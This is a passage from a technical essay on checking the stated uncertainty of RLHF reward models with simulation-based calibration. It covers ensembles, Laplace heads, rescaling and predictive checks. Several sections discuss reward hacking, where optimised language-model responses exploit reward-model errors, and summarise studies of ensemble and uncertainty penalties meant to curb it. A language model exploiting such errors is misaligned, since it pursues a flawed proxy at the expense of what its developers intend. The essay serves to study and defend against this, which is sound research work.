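The two priors in *RewardUQ*'s formulas matter even more. Suppose the embedding differences have length 1 and spread evenly over 512 weights. The 62,000 comparisons then contribute 121 per weight to the unweighted matrix. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the fitted centre implies a prior precision (one over the variance) of 620, while the width formula uses 0.01. If the tester draws the true weights from the narrow prior, with precision 620, and leaves both formulas unchanged, the correct posterior precision is about 650 but the formula gives 121. The posterior variance is then about five times too large, even though leaving the comparisons unweighted reduces it. If the tester changes the width formula to use 620 as well,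 $c$ is 0.88. If the tester instead changes the centre to use the wide prior, $c$ is about 0.04. A pass or fail result for this head is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states which prior the tester kept.

### Ensembles that fit the comparisons too well

Ordinary training moves the weights toward the maximum of the joint likelihood, but the truth is not at the maximum. In a head with 512 well-determined weights, the truth's log-likelihood is on average 256 below the maximum, with a standard deviation of 16. Over 62,000 comparisons, 256 is a difference of 0.004 per comparison, which is too small to notice in a training curve. If every ensemble member ends within 100 of the maximum, the truth will rank last in essentially every simulation.

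The earlier example with one unknown number shows the same fault. The ensemble without label noise had a tenth of the correct variance after nine observations and a hundredth after 99, so the chance that the true value fits the observations better than a draw from the ensemble fell from 20% to 6%. More comparisons make the fault worse because the ensemble members converge on the best fit faster than the correct posterior narrows around it.

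Penalties that keep the members apart can help, but developers don't always use them. For some base models, *RewardUQ*'s hyperparameter search selected $\lambda = 0$ for the ensemble of heads, which removes the pull towards the starting weights. Yang and colleagues mention earlier criticism that the members of plain LoRA ensembles are too alike, and a proposal to make them more diverse with extra regularisation.

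Large networks can overfit much more severely. In the setting that Sur and colleagues studied, with random Gaussian features, a linear model can fit coin-flip labels perfectly once it has more than half as many parameters as observations. The likelihood then has no maximum at any finite weights, because scaling up the weights always improves the fit. A fine-tuned language model has far more parameters than there are comparisons, and if training runs long enough, the ensemble's members may fit almost every comparison. *RewardUQ* makes only one pass through the data, which limits this overfitting. Stopping very early has the opposite effect, since undertrained members fit the comparisons worse than the truth does, which raises the truth's ranks.

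An ensemble has no stated prior, so its developer could blame low ranks on the tester's choice of true reward functions. This defence is weak for directions that the comparisons determine well, because the correct posterior is nearly the same under any reasonable prior. It is stronger for a network that can fit every comparison, because a near-perfect fit would be plausible if people almost never contradicted the true reward function.

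But the agreement rate of real annotators limits that argument. If margins are normally distributed with variance 1, annotators agree 59% of the time. Even the true reward function then scores the winner higher in only about 68% of comparisons, and its average log-likelihood is −0.60, so a member that gets 95% of its training comparisons right has fitted noise. If the ranks stay low for every generator with a realistic agreement rate, the fault is real. It may still be confined to the responses in the dataset, since members that agree on those can disagree widely about others.

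### Wrong correlations and small biases

The formula for $c$ assumes the same width error in every direction. Modrák and colleagues tested a posterior that violates this assumption. It had the correct centre and variance for each of two unknown means but omitted the correlation of 0.8 between them. Checks on the individual means didn't detect the error. Checks on the sum, difference, product and likelihoods all detected it fairly quickly, and the joint likelihood was the first to show a serious problem.

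The width factors explain this. The correct variances of the sum and difference of the two means are proportional to 1 + 0.8 and 1 − 0.8, respectively. Independent draws give 1 for both, so $c$ is 0.56 for the sum and 5 for the difference. The difference dominates the likelihood, and with a flat prior the truth would have a higher likelihood than a draw 67% of the time. Whenever the individual variances are right and only the correlations are missing, the draws' average shortfall is at least as large as the truth's, so the ranks tend to be high.

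For reward models this case is perhaps too favourable. Modrák and colleagues mention mean-field variational inference, an approximation that treats parameters as independent, as a method that can't represent correlations. When such a method fits a normal distribution to a correlated normal posterior, it also makes the individual variances too small. It sets each one to $1/H_{jj}$, where $H_{jj}$ is a diagonal entry of the Hessian. A Laplace approximation that discards the off-diagonal entries does the same. Twice the average shortfall of its draws is then

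$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} H_{jj}\cdot\frac{1}{H_{jj}} = d$$

which is exactly the truth's average. In the model with two means, this gives $c = 0.2$ for the sum and $c = 1.8$ for the difference, and the truth beats a draw 45% of the time. The joint likelihood barely notices the error. The individual means notice it easily, because their variances are only 36% of the correct ones and about 32% of truths fall outside the central 90% interval.

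In another case study, Modrák and colleagues gave the posterior a small bias by shifting each mean in every simulation by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. The correct posterior standard deviation was 0.5. All the test quantities eventually showed the problem, but the likelihoods and the difference showed it noticeably sooner than the rest. The bias is only 0.6 posterior standard deviations for each mean, but 1.3 for the difference, because its posterior is much narrower.

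They are still cautious about using extra test quantities to catch small errors, because a posterior that is close to correct gives nearly correct results for most test quantities. The gain here came from the strong correlation. In a large reward head, it can also come from adding up many small errors, as the table of width factors shows.

### Errors that cancel

A bias pushes the likelihood ranks up and a narrow posterior pushes them down, so the two can cancel. Suppose the draws have variance $c$ times the correct one, and their centre is a distance $\delta$ from $\hat\theta$, measured in posterior standard deviations. Twice their average shortfall is $cd + \delta^2$. This equals the truth's average of $d$ when

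$$\delta^2 = (1-c)\,d$$

With $c = 0.5$ and a hundred parameters, the squared shift has to be 50, which is a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations in each direction. This could easily happen by accident, because a penalty that is too strong moves the centre of a Laplace head towards zero, and dropping the Hessian's weights makes the head narrower.

When the shift is random, with independent normal components of variance $1-c$, a single draw has exactly the same distribution around $\hat\theta$ as the truth, so the truth ranks above it half the time. A test of the average rank therefore has no power against this error.

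The histogram can still reveal it. All the draws in one simulation share the same shift, so their shortfalls are too close together, and the truth lands above or below nearly all of them too often. With $c = 0.5$ and a hundred parameters, about 20% of the truths, instead of 10%, fall in the top or bottom 5% of ranks. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test typically needs about 500 simulations to detect this. With $c = 0.1$, the share is about 59% and about 30 simulations are enough. This is the reason to run the ECDF band alongside the average rank.

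Single margins are more sensitive here. With $c = 0.5$, a true margin falls outside its central 90% interval about 34% of the time, and the same test needs only about 110 simulations. Ranking by the joint likelihood alone could miss an error that any calibration check on margins would find.

Width errors can also cancel between datasets. Modrák and colleagues prove that if a stated posterior for some quantity is wrong but its ranks are uniform overall, the ranks must be non-uniform within some group of datasets. For example, a method that reports the same width for every dataset can be too narrow when the annotators are nearly unanimous and too wide when they are split. Comparing the ranks for simulations with high and low agreement would reveal these errors.

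### Rescaling the posterior

If a posterior has the wrong width, the simulations also indicate how to correct it. In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai, Greengard and colleagues stretch the draws around their mean by a constant factor, which they learn from truths drawn from the prior. They choose this factor in two ways. The coverage method searches a grid for the factor at which, say, 90% of the truths fall inside the 90% interval. The other method computes a z-score for each simulation,

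$$z = \frac{\text{truth} - \text{mean of the draws}}{\text{standard deviation of the draws}}$$

and uses the standard deviation of the z-scores as the factor. A calibrated posterior gives a factor of 1. The coverage method can find a different factor for each interval, while the z-score method gives one factor for all of them and needs no search.

They first tried both methods on a normal model with one unknown, after deliberately dividing the posterior's standard deviation by 3. The coverage method gave correction factors of 3.10, 2.98, 3.07 and 3.17 for the 95%, 90%, 80% and 50% intervals. The z-score method gave a single factor of 3.08, and the intervals widened by that factor contained 95.1%, 90.9%, 79.6% and 47.5% of the true values.

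In their second test, Cai and colleagues used a real approximation. They fitted the eight-schools model, a standard teaching example that estimates the effects of coaching in eight schools and their overall mean, with a fast approximate method called automatic differentiation variational inference (ADVI). For the overall mean, with 1,000 simulations and 1,000 draws in each, the z-score method gave a factor of 2.48 and the coverage method gave factors between 2.41 and 2.56. After the z-score correction, the 95% interval contained 95.8% of the true values and the 50% interval contained 50.5%.

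A slower method, treated as correct, gave posteriors only about twice as wide as ADVI's. ADVI's intervals had to be stretched by more than this because they also had to cover errors in the posteriors' centres. These errors varied between simulations and averaged about zero.

The truths were spread around ADVI's centres with 2.48/2 = 1.24 times the correct standard deviation, or 1.54 times the correct variance. The shifts account for the extra 0.54, so their standard deviation was about 0.7 times the correct posterior's. The repaired posterior has calibrated intervals but is 24% wider than a correct one. If the overall mean were the only unknown, the truth would have a higher joint likelihood than a repaired draw 61% of the time. The joint likelihood can therefore still detect a fault that checking the repaired intervals would miss.

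Margins are the natural quantities to rescale in a reward model, and different margins may need different factors. Cai and colleagues say that correcting an approximate distribution in many dimensions is generally impossible, and aim only to correct one number at a time. A tester can pool the z-scores of many margins to get a single factor, but this helps only if the width error is about the same in every direction, which is not the case for the unweighted head.

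The right factor can also differ between datasets. In the earlier example with ten comparisons of the same pair, the unweighted variance was 0.09 whatever the result. The standard deviation must be multiplied by about 1.8 after five wins and five losses, but by 2.2 after ten wins. A single factor between these values leaves one posterior too wide and the other too narrow, even if the average coverage is right. Keeping the weights, as Cercola and colleagues do, is the better repair for this head because it corrects both cases.

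Rescaling makes more sense for an ensemble, where no exact formula is available. The developer can also reuse the scaling factor on other datasets of the same kind. The factor is only right for true reward functions like those drawn from the chosen prior, and these may be far from the reward functions that fit the real comparisons. Cai and colleagues also tried drawing the true reward functions from the posterior, which raises problems that a later section covers.

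The tester has to check the rescaled method on simulations that were not used to determine the scaling factor. Ranking by the joint likelihood is useful in this check because a posterior stretched to cover a wrong centre can pass on every margin and still give high likelihood ranks.

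## Errors the joint likelihood cannot see, and what to add

The joint likelihood depends on a reward function only through its margins on the compared pairs. A stated posterior can therefore be wrong about every other response and still get uniform ranks. This matters because a language model in training soon starts to produce those other responses.

### The limit and a two-feature example

The proof takes a few lines. Let $m(r) = (m_1, \dots, m_n)$ be the margins that $r$ gives to the $n$ compared pairs. Then

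$$\log p(D \mid r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma(m_i) = h\big(m(r)\big)$$

and $h$ has no other input. Now take two methods whose draws have the same joint distribution of $m(r)$ on every dataset. The log-likelihoods of their draws then have the same distribution too, and the log-likelihood of the truth doesn't depend on the method. Since the rank only counts the draws below the truth, it has the same distribution for both methods, however much they differ on other responses. Running more simulations doesn't help.

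Suppose a response has two features, accuracy and length, and its reward is $\theta_1 \times \text{accuracy} + \theta_2 \times \text{length}$. Both weights have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. People judge ten pairs of equally long responses, where one response in each pair is more accurate by one unit, and they prefer the more accurate response every time. As in the earlier example with ten wins, the posterior for $\theta_1$ is centred at 1.63 and has a variance of 0.42. The posterior for $\theta_2$ is the same as its prior, because $\theta_2$ cancels from every margin.

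A faulty method gives the right posterior for $\theta_1$ but gives $\theta_2$ a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01. This could happen if all the members of an ensemble started from nearly the same weights. The faulty method's likelihood ranks are exactly the same as those of the correct posterior.

The fault matters as soon as a developer trains a language model on $\mu - v/(2\beta)$, the penalised reward from the first section. With $\beta = 0.1$, making a response $x$ units longer than usual changes its penalised reward by $-5x^2$ under the correct posterior, so training does not change the length. Under the faulty posterior the change is $0.5x - 0.05x^2$, which is highest at $x = 5$. Only the separate penalty on drift then discourages the language model from making its responses five units longer, although no comparison supports this and it is as likely to lower the true reward as to raise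 it.

Ranking the truth by the margin between a longer response and an ordinary one reveals the error. About 88% of the true margins fall outside the faulty method's 90% interval, so ten simulations are usually enough to detect the error.

Real comparisons vary in nearly every direction, but only slightly in some. Suppose that in one direction the comparisons contribute a precision of $s$ and the prior contributes $\lambda$. Doubling the stated variance in that direction adds $s/(s+\lambda)$ to twice the average shortfall of a draw. The increase is close to 1 where the comparisons dominate, but only 0.01 where the prior supplies 99% of the precision. Doubling the variance in a hundred such weakly determined directions therefore shifts the average about as much as doubling it in one well-determined direction.

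### Arbitrary constants

Adding a constant to every reward changes no margin, so ordinary training leaves the constant arbitrary. Suppose one ensemble member gives two responses the rewards 2 and 0, and another gives them 12 and 10. The members agree exactly about the margin, but each response's reward has a standard deviation of 7.1 across the members. With $\beta = 2$, *RewardUQ*'s bounds on the preference probability are almost 0 and almost 1. The joint likelihood doesn't reveal this inflated spread.

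*RewardUQ* deals with the problem by adding a penalty to each member's training loss:

$$\frac{\gamma}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(r_k(x_i, y_{w,i}) + r_k(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)^2$$

The penalty is zero when the two rewards in every pair add up to zero. In the example, the first member must subtract 1 from its rewards and the second must subtract 11. Both then give 1 and −1, and the spread disappears. *RewardUQ* describes this step as crucial but often overlooked, and credits the idea to *Helping or Herding?*, a paper on ensembles of reward models by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023).

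The harm from the constants depends on how the developer uses the uncertainty. If the constants are unrelated to the members' other disagreements, they raise the variance of every response by the same amount. A variance penalty then increases equally for all responses to a prompt, which has no effect on training. With only a few members, though, the constants will be correlated with the other disagreements by chance, and the penalty will favour some responses for no reason. Using the lowest reward from any member is worse. If the constants differ enough, the same member always gives the lowest reward, and the ensemble is no better than a single model.

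The constant can also vary between prompts, because both responses in a comparison normally answer the same prompt. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that the average disagreement among reward models is the sum of two terms, one from these prompt-level offsets and one from errors on individual responses. Putting all the models on a common overall scale doesn't remove the offset term.

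A simple way to look for this fault is to compute each draw's average reward over the responses to a prompt. If these averages vary much more between draws than the margins do, the error bars mostly reflect arbitrary constants, and the developer can centre the rewards or base the uncertainty on margins. Ranking raw rewards in SBC is a poor check because the constants of the simulated truths are arbitrary too.

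### Responses found by optimisation

As Liu and colleagues point out, accurate prediction on the compared responses does not guarantee reliable rewards for the ones that an optimised language model writes. Even the simplest form of optimisation quickly reaches unusual responses. In best-of-$N$ selection, the language model writes $N$ responses and a program returns the one with the highest reward. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average true quality of the returned response as

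$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

Here $u$ is a response's position among all rewards for its prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and $Q(u)$ is the average true quality at that position. With $N = 64$, the returned response comes from the top 1% of rewards 47% of the time. A fault confined to that 1% would hardly change an average over ordinary responses, but it would affect nearly half of the returned responses.

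Researchers first tried ensembles. Hahami and colleagues report that Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reduced reward hacking (the exploitation of a reward model's errors) by penalising disagreement between ensemble members. Zhai and colleagues (2023) used an ensemble of deliberately diverse LoRA adapters for the same purpose. Afrin and Shihab summarise two of the main studies that found limits to ensembles. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving found only a weak relation between estimated epistemic uncertainty and actual error. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles helped more when their members already differed before reward-model training, and that all members shared some errors.

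Afrin and Shihab explain the last result by splitting the error of ensemble member $j$ into a shared part $c$ and an individual part $u_j$. With $J$ members,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u_j)$$

The second formula leaves out the error $c$ that all ensemble members share, so the members can agree closely and all be wrong. Nobody can recover $c$ from the scores alone, because raising a response's true quality and lowering every member's error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged.

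In a test on reward models from several families, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This is close to the value for four perfect posterior draws, which is 1.6. Given the comparisons, the truth and the draws are independent with the same variance $v$, so the difference between a draw and the truth, which is the draw's error, has variance $2v$. Any two errors share the same truth, so their covariance is $v$ and their correlation is 0.5. Afrin and Shihab's formula for the effective number of models is $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$, where $J$ is the number of models and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. With four models, a correlation of 0.5 gives 1.6, and an effective number of 1.5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

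The variance among ensemble members is $(1-\rho)/\rho$ times the mean squared error of the centre of the distribution they come from, where $\rho$ is the correlation between members' errors. Afrin and Shihab measured a correlation of 0.56, which gives a ratio of 0.8, so the ensemble is only slightly too narrow. At a correlation of 0.9 the ratio would be 0.11. The true correlation may be lower than 0.56, because they measured errors against another learned model, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole ensemble. But 0.56 is an average over all candidate responses, and optimisation selects the extreme ones, where the correlation may be different.

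Their best-of-32 experiment, on 120 test problems from the grade-school mathematics dataset GSM8K, did select extreme responses. Averaging five reward models raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over a single model. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement added 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 4.2. The test was not very sensitive because the language model produced a correct candidate for only 41% of the problems.

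In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found a much larger effect from a different kind of uncertainty. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts badly on unusual responses, and they subtracted its error from the reward. The table shows the accuracy of the selected answers at the best $N$ and at $N = 512$. The other two tests are MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks.

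| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best. Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000 and the penalty moved it to 996th, but that answer also lacked the required final line. The penalty also isn't a posterior. A network that predicted the features more accurately, and so gave smaller errors, was less useful for selection. SBC can't test this method because there are no reward functions to draw.

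Optimisation doesn't always do such damage. Gui and colleagues examined 65 task and reward-model combinations, with 32 responses per prompt, and found few failures, all in code generation. In their own sets of 256 answers to GSM8K and MATH-500 problems, no reward model that saw both question and answer showed a statistically supported decline. They used different reward models and smaller values of $N$ than Yu and colleagues, so the results are compatible. How much the uncertainty of extreme responses matters seems to depend heavily on the reward model and the task.

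There is less evidence from full training. The coverage guarantee in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* assumes that the new responses are exchangeable with the calibration data, and the paper warns that a severe shift during training may break this assumption. The abstract reports less reward hacking, but the main experiments measure prediction on held-out data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tracked disagreement among three reward models during training. The disagreement averaged 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09 in three runs that started from increasingly cautious language models. The paper concludes that caution makes reward hacking worse, but three runs are too few to support that conclusion. Its measure of hacking also fell to about −3 million at one point, which is what dividing by a starting accuracy of zero would produce.

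### Ranking by the margins of optimised responses

In a simulation, the true reward of every response is known, so SBC can detect errors that all the members share. The tester needs a test quantity that involves optimised responses:

1. Before the simulations, have the language model write $N$ responses to each of, say, 100 prompts, and store their embeddings.
2. In each simulation, after the refit, select for each prompt the response with the highest mean reward under the stated posterior, and another response at random.
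3. Compute the margin between the two under the true reward function and under each draw. Average the margins over the prompts and rank the truth by this average.

Low ranks mean that the draws overstate how much the selection improves the responses. Averaging over prompts makes the test more sensitive to shared errors, such as a wrong weight on length, because these add up while unrelated errors cancel out. The test adds little computation for a linear head, since the language model generates and processes the responses only once.

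Step 2 must not use the same draws as step 3. A correct posterior gives uniform ranks for any test quantity that depends only on the reward function and the comparisons, but not for one that also depends on the draws. Suppose 64 candidates all have the same posterior mean and independent errors, and the tester selects the one with the highest average reward over eight correct draws. Those draws tend to overrate the selected candidate, so its true reward exceeds its reward under any one of them only about 27% of the time instead of half. With the Laplace head, the tester can select with $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$, which depends only on the comparisons. With an ensemble, the tester has to use some members for selection and the rest for ranking.

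A developer who optimises against the average of eight members faces this overstatement in practice, but it comes from having so few draws and would occur even if every draw were correct.

$N$ should match the application. If a reward model is wrong only about the 0.1% of responses it scores highest, best-of-16 selection picks one of them 1.6% of the time and best-of-512 selection 40% of the time. If the application is full training, repeating it in every simulation would take far too much compute, so the tester can instead take responses from an earlier training run, pair them with ordinary ones, and use the same pairs in all the simulations.

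Where there are no comparisons, the correct posterior is the prior, so the result depends almost entirely on the generator of the simulated truths. The simulation also leaves out every error that comes from the embeddings if the simulated truth is a linear head on the same embeddings as the model under test. Generating some truths from another language model's embeddings includes these errors, but the method then has the wrong model, and even exact computation can fail.

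### Errors in the prior

The likelihood is also slow to reveal an error in the prior. Modrák and colleagues illustrate this with a question from the Stan forum, where a user wanted to sample several probabilities in increasing order that add up to one. One of the proposed programs samples ordered positive numbers $v_1 < \dots < v_{K-1}$ and converts them:

$$x_1 = \frac{1}{s}, \qquad x_{k+1} = \frac{e^{v_k}}{s}, \qquad s = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} e^{v_k}$$

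A program that samples $v$ in place of $x$ has to multiply the density by a correction factor, the Jacobian determinant. The derivation wrongly had $s^{K-1}$ instead of $s^K$ in this factor's denominator.

They tested the program with four probabilities and ten observations. The results were only slightly biased, and they doubt an informal look would have caught the error. SBC detected it fairly quickly when they ranked by $x_1$ or the log prior density, but much more slowly when they ranked by the likelihood.

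The ideal ratio $g$ from the section on ignored comparisons explains why. If a method uses the likelihood correctly but has the prior $\tilde p$ where it should have $p$, the likelihood cancels:

$$g(r, D) = \frac{p(r \mid D)}{q(r \mid D)} \propto \frac{p(r)}{\tilde p(r)}$$

The missing power of $s$ makes the stated density too large by a factor of $s = 1/x_1$. The ratio is therefore proportional to $x_1$, so for this bug, ranking by the first probability gives the same order as ranking by the ideal quantity.

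For a linear reward head, the most likely mistake is the wrong prior variance. In that case the ratio depends only on $\|\theta\|^2$, and so does the log prior density, which is $-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ plus a constant, so ranking by the log prior density is ideal for detecting this error. Suppose the comparisons determine 100 of 512 weights tightly and do not constrain the others, and the method's prior variance is 10% too large. The likelihood ranks stay almost uniform, but the true weights have a higher log prior density than a draw from the method's posterior about 83% of the time.

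An ensemble without a stated prior has no such density. A rough substitute is the sum of squared rewards over a fixed set of responses, with the rewards first centred within each prompt. This checks whether the reward functions have the right overall scale, again relative to the tester's generator.

### Errors that cancel between datasets

Some wrong posteriors pass because their errors cancel across datasets, unlike the errors of width and centre in the last section, which cancel within a single dataset. Modrák and colleagues built an extreme case from their model with two unknown means. They distorted draws from the correct posterior so that the true mean ranked low too often when the average measurement was positive, and high too often when it was negative. Over all the simulations, the ranks of each mean were still uniform.

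Ranking by the absolute value of a mean revealed the problem immediately. When the measurements are negative, the mean is usually negative too, so taking the absolute value reverses the order of the draws. High ranks become low ones, and the two errors add up. The product of the two means and the joint likelihood also revealed the problem after enough simulations, but Modrák and colleagues warn that this won't always happen.

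In a reward model, the matching test quantities are the absolute margin on one pair and the product of the margins on two related pairs. They deserve a low priority, because Modrák and colleagues had to construct their example carefully and could not think of a realistic bug for which such a quantity would be the best test. The realistic way for errors to cancel between datasets is for a method to ignore comparisons, and the joint likelihood already detects that.

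### Annotators who do not follow the Bradley–Terry model

None of these test quantities can reveal that real people choose differently from the simulated ones. Suppose three equal-sized groups of annotators rank three responses in the orders A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two thirds of the annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No reward function can reproduce this cycle, because its margins of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero and so cannot all be positive.

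With 300 comparisons of each pair and a wide prior, the Bradley–Terry posterior puts all three margins near zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Under this posterior, A's chance of beating B is between 45% and 55%, but the true chance is 67%. A program that computes this posterior perfectly will pass SBC for every test quantity, because the simulated annotators produce such cycles only by chance.

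Annotators may also be less consistent about some responses than others. As in the earlier example of a head with a mean and a variance, a noisy margin with a mean of 2 can produce the same preferences as an exact margin of 1, so a reward model that assumes no noise will underestimate the mean margin.

Modrák and colleagues recommend combining SBC with checks on the real data, such as posterior predictive checks. In a posterior predictive check, the tester fits the posterior to the real comparisons, simulates new comparisons from it, and compares the two sets in some chosen respect. In the cycle, the simulations would give A about 150 wins over B, with a standard deviation of about 11, while the real number is 200.

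The joint likelihood would be a bad summary here. When all the margins are zero, every possible set of answers has the same likelihood, so the real comparisons would look normal. Win counts for single pairs or groups of similar pairs are better summaries, and so is the agreement rate between annotators.

SBC can still measure how much a particular departure from the model would matter. The tester simulates annotators who come from several groups or have noisy rewards, then fits the usual Bradley–Terry model. The ranks show how miscalibrated the stated uncertainty would be under that departure. But the tester has to think of the departure first, and only real comparisons can show whether it occurs.

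### The cost of testing many quantities

Most of these additions need no further refits. Their main drawback is that every test has to be stricter to keep false failures rare, so real faults take more simulations to detect. The table assumes independent tests and an overall error rate of 5%. Its last column gives the number of simulations, relative to a single test, needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given shift in the average rank.

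| Number of quantities | Chance of a false failure at 5% each | Level for each test after correction | Simulations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| 5 | 23% | 1% | 1.5 times |
| 20 | 64% | 0.25% | 1.9 times |
| 100 | 99% | 0.05% | 2.4 times |

The burden of testing more quantities grows slowly, so testing a handful of well-chosen ones is practical. It is often smaller than the table suggests. Modrák and colleagues observed that test quantities computed from the same inputs tend to depart from uniformity to a similar degree, which makes correcting for multiple tests less urgent. They leave open how to measure this overlap and use it in a formal correction.

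Their default is to rank by every individual parameter, the joint likelihood, and a few other quantities suited to the model's purpose. Ranking by every parameter doesn't suit reward models, because a head has hundreds of weights and a single weight means little. A few margins can replace the weights, including the average margin of optimised responses. The log prior density can be added where the method has a prior, and subset likelihoods where the data handling is complicated.

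The tester can divide the 5% unequally among the quantities. If the joint likelihood gets half and four others share the rest, the joint likelihood needs only about 20% more simulations than it would alone, and the other four each need about 60% more.

With a linear head, a simpler way is to look at as many quantities as the tester likes in a first batch of simulations, pick the most suspicious-looking one, and test it alone on a fresh batch. The extra simulations take only minutes. Refitting an ensemble of LoRA adapters takes far too much compute for this, so the tester has to choose the quantities before the first run.

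## Checking the model fitted to the real comparisons

SBC draws its true reward functions from the prior, so its result is an average over functions that may be very unlike the one the developer has learned. For the Laplace head without its weights, the width factor $c$ was about 0.04 at an agreement rate of 92% and about 0.21 at 59%. If the prior implies a rate of 92% and the real annotators show 59%, the head fails either way, but only 0.21 describes the uncertainty the developer will use.

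*Posterior SBC*, by Säilynoja and colleagues, describes two ways that averaging over the prior can mislead. The prior may cover two regions where the method has opposite biases, so that the errors cancel in the ranks. Or the method may fail only in a region that the real data rule out, so the tester spends time investigating a problem that doesn't affect the fit.

### The likelihood of the real comparisons

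The check on the real fit that takes the least computation needs no simulation. The tester computes the joint log-likelihood of the real comparisons under draws from the prior, draws from the stated posterior, and a coin flip. The coin flip gives every comparison a probability of one half, so its total is $-n \log 2$. The table shows the expected values for 62,000 comparisons and a head with 512 well-determined weights, if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and the true margins have a variance of 1.

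| Reward function | Log-likelihood per comparison | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from a prior with a margin variance of 1 | −0.806 | −50,000 |
| Coin flip | −0.693 | −43,000 |
| The truth, or a draw from the correct posterior | −0.599 | −37,200 |
| Best fit to the comparisons | −0.595 | −36,900 |

A prior draw scores worse than a coin flip because it often assigns a high probability to the wrong response. If the posterior draws score no higher than the prior draws, the method probably hasn't used the information in the comparisons, unless they contain almost none.

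A rise in log-likelihood that only reaches the coin-flip level doesn't show learning either, because any method that shrinks all its margins to zero gains about 7,000 without any information about the winners. The tester can check for this by adding up a draw's margins. Since $\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m) = m$, the sum equals the log-likelihood the draw would lose if every winner and loser were swapped. The sum is about 25,600 for the true reward function in the table and close to zero for a draw that contains no information about the winners.

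A large rise doesn't show that the posterior is calibrated. An ensemble whose members all equal the best fit expresses no uncertainty, yet it scores 256 higher than the correct posterior. On real data the tester doesn't know the correct posterior's score, and could easily attribute a difference of 256 to the true margins, because a variance of 1.06 in those margins would raise the total by about as much. A method that ignores a random 5% of the comparisons is even harder to detect, because its score drops by only about 27.

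For a linear head, a single fit does give some evidence about the width. By the earlier derivation, draws with width factor $c$ score $cd/2$ below the fitted weights on average, which is 256 here if $c = 1$. The drop is only about 54 for the unweighted head, where $c \approx 0.21$, and several thousand with the bug that keeps only the last batch of the Hessian.

This check works only if the tester knows how many directions the comparisons determine, so it can't be used on most ensembles. It also fails to detect the approximation that discards correlations, because the average drop for that approximation is also exactly $d/2$.

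### Using the same data twice

The usual summary of a posterior predictive check, which the previous section recommended, is a p-value,

$$p = P\big(T(D^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(D) \mid D\big)$$

where $T$ is some statistic, such as the number of times A beats B, and $D^{\text{rep}}$ is a dataset simulated from the fitted posterior. The weakness is that $D$ appears twice, once in fitting the posterior and once in judging it. Suppose the model can set the margin of A over B freely and has a wide prior. After seven wins in ten comparisons it simulates about seven wins, and after three it simulates about three. The p-value is near one half both times. The check could detect the cycle of preferences in the previous section only because no reward function can reproduce a cycle.

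In *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, Tesso and Vehtari (2026) explain that these p-values generally cluster around 0.5 even when the model is true. An ordinary-looking p-value of 0.2 may therefore be quite surprising. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) concludes that such checks tend to miss real misfit.

The joint likelihood is an especially poor statistic for this purpose. Take a linear head trained without a penalty. Let $a_i$ be the first response's embedding minus the second's, let $y_i$ be 1 if the first response won and 0 otherwise, and let $p_i$ be its fitted chance of winning. The real comparisons' log-likelihood at the best fit $\hat\theta$, minus the average log-likelihood of comparisons simulated from $\hat\theta$, is

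$$\hat\theta^\top \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - p_i)\,a_i = 0$$

The sum is the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is zero at a maximum, so the real comparisons always look exactly average by this measure, whatever the annotators did. A posterior collapsed onto the best fit therefore always passes a predictive check based on this statistic perfectly, a possibility that Deistler and colleagues warn about for predictive checks in general.

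Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, show the same failure to detect a bad model in a regression with 100 coefficients and 50 observations. They widened the prior until the model overfitted badly, and measured misfit by the average squared residual in standard units. The posterior predictive check still accepted the model, while the same check on fresh data rejected it. Other statisticians have proposed adjusting the p-values so that they are uniform when the model is true. Moran and colleagues found that this corrects the rate of false alarms but doesn't necessarily make the check better at detecting a wrong model.

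A failed predictive check indicates a problem but doesn't identify its cause. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* notes that the inference may be wrong or the simulator may be unable to produce the observed data. For a reward model, this means that either the posterior is bad or the annotators don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### Posterior SBC

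Posterior SBC tests the computation near the real fit without judging the fit by the data that produced it. It treats the posterior given the real comparisons as the prior for a second round of learning. For a reward model the steps are:

1. Fit the method to the real comparisons $D$, and take one draw $r^*$ from its stated posterior.
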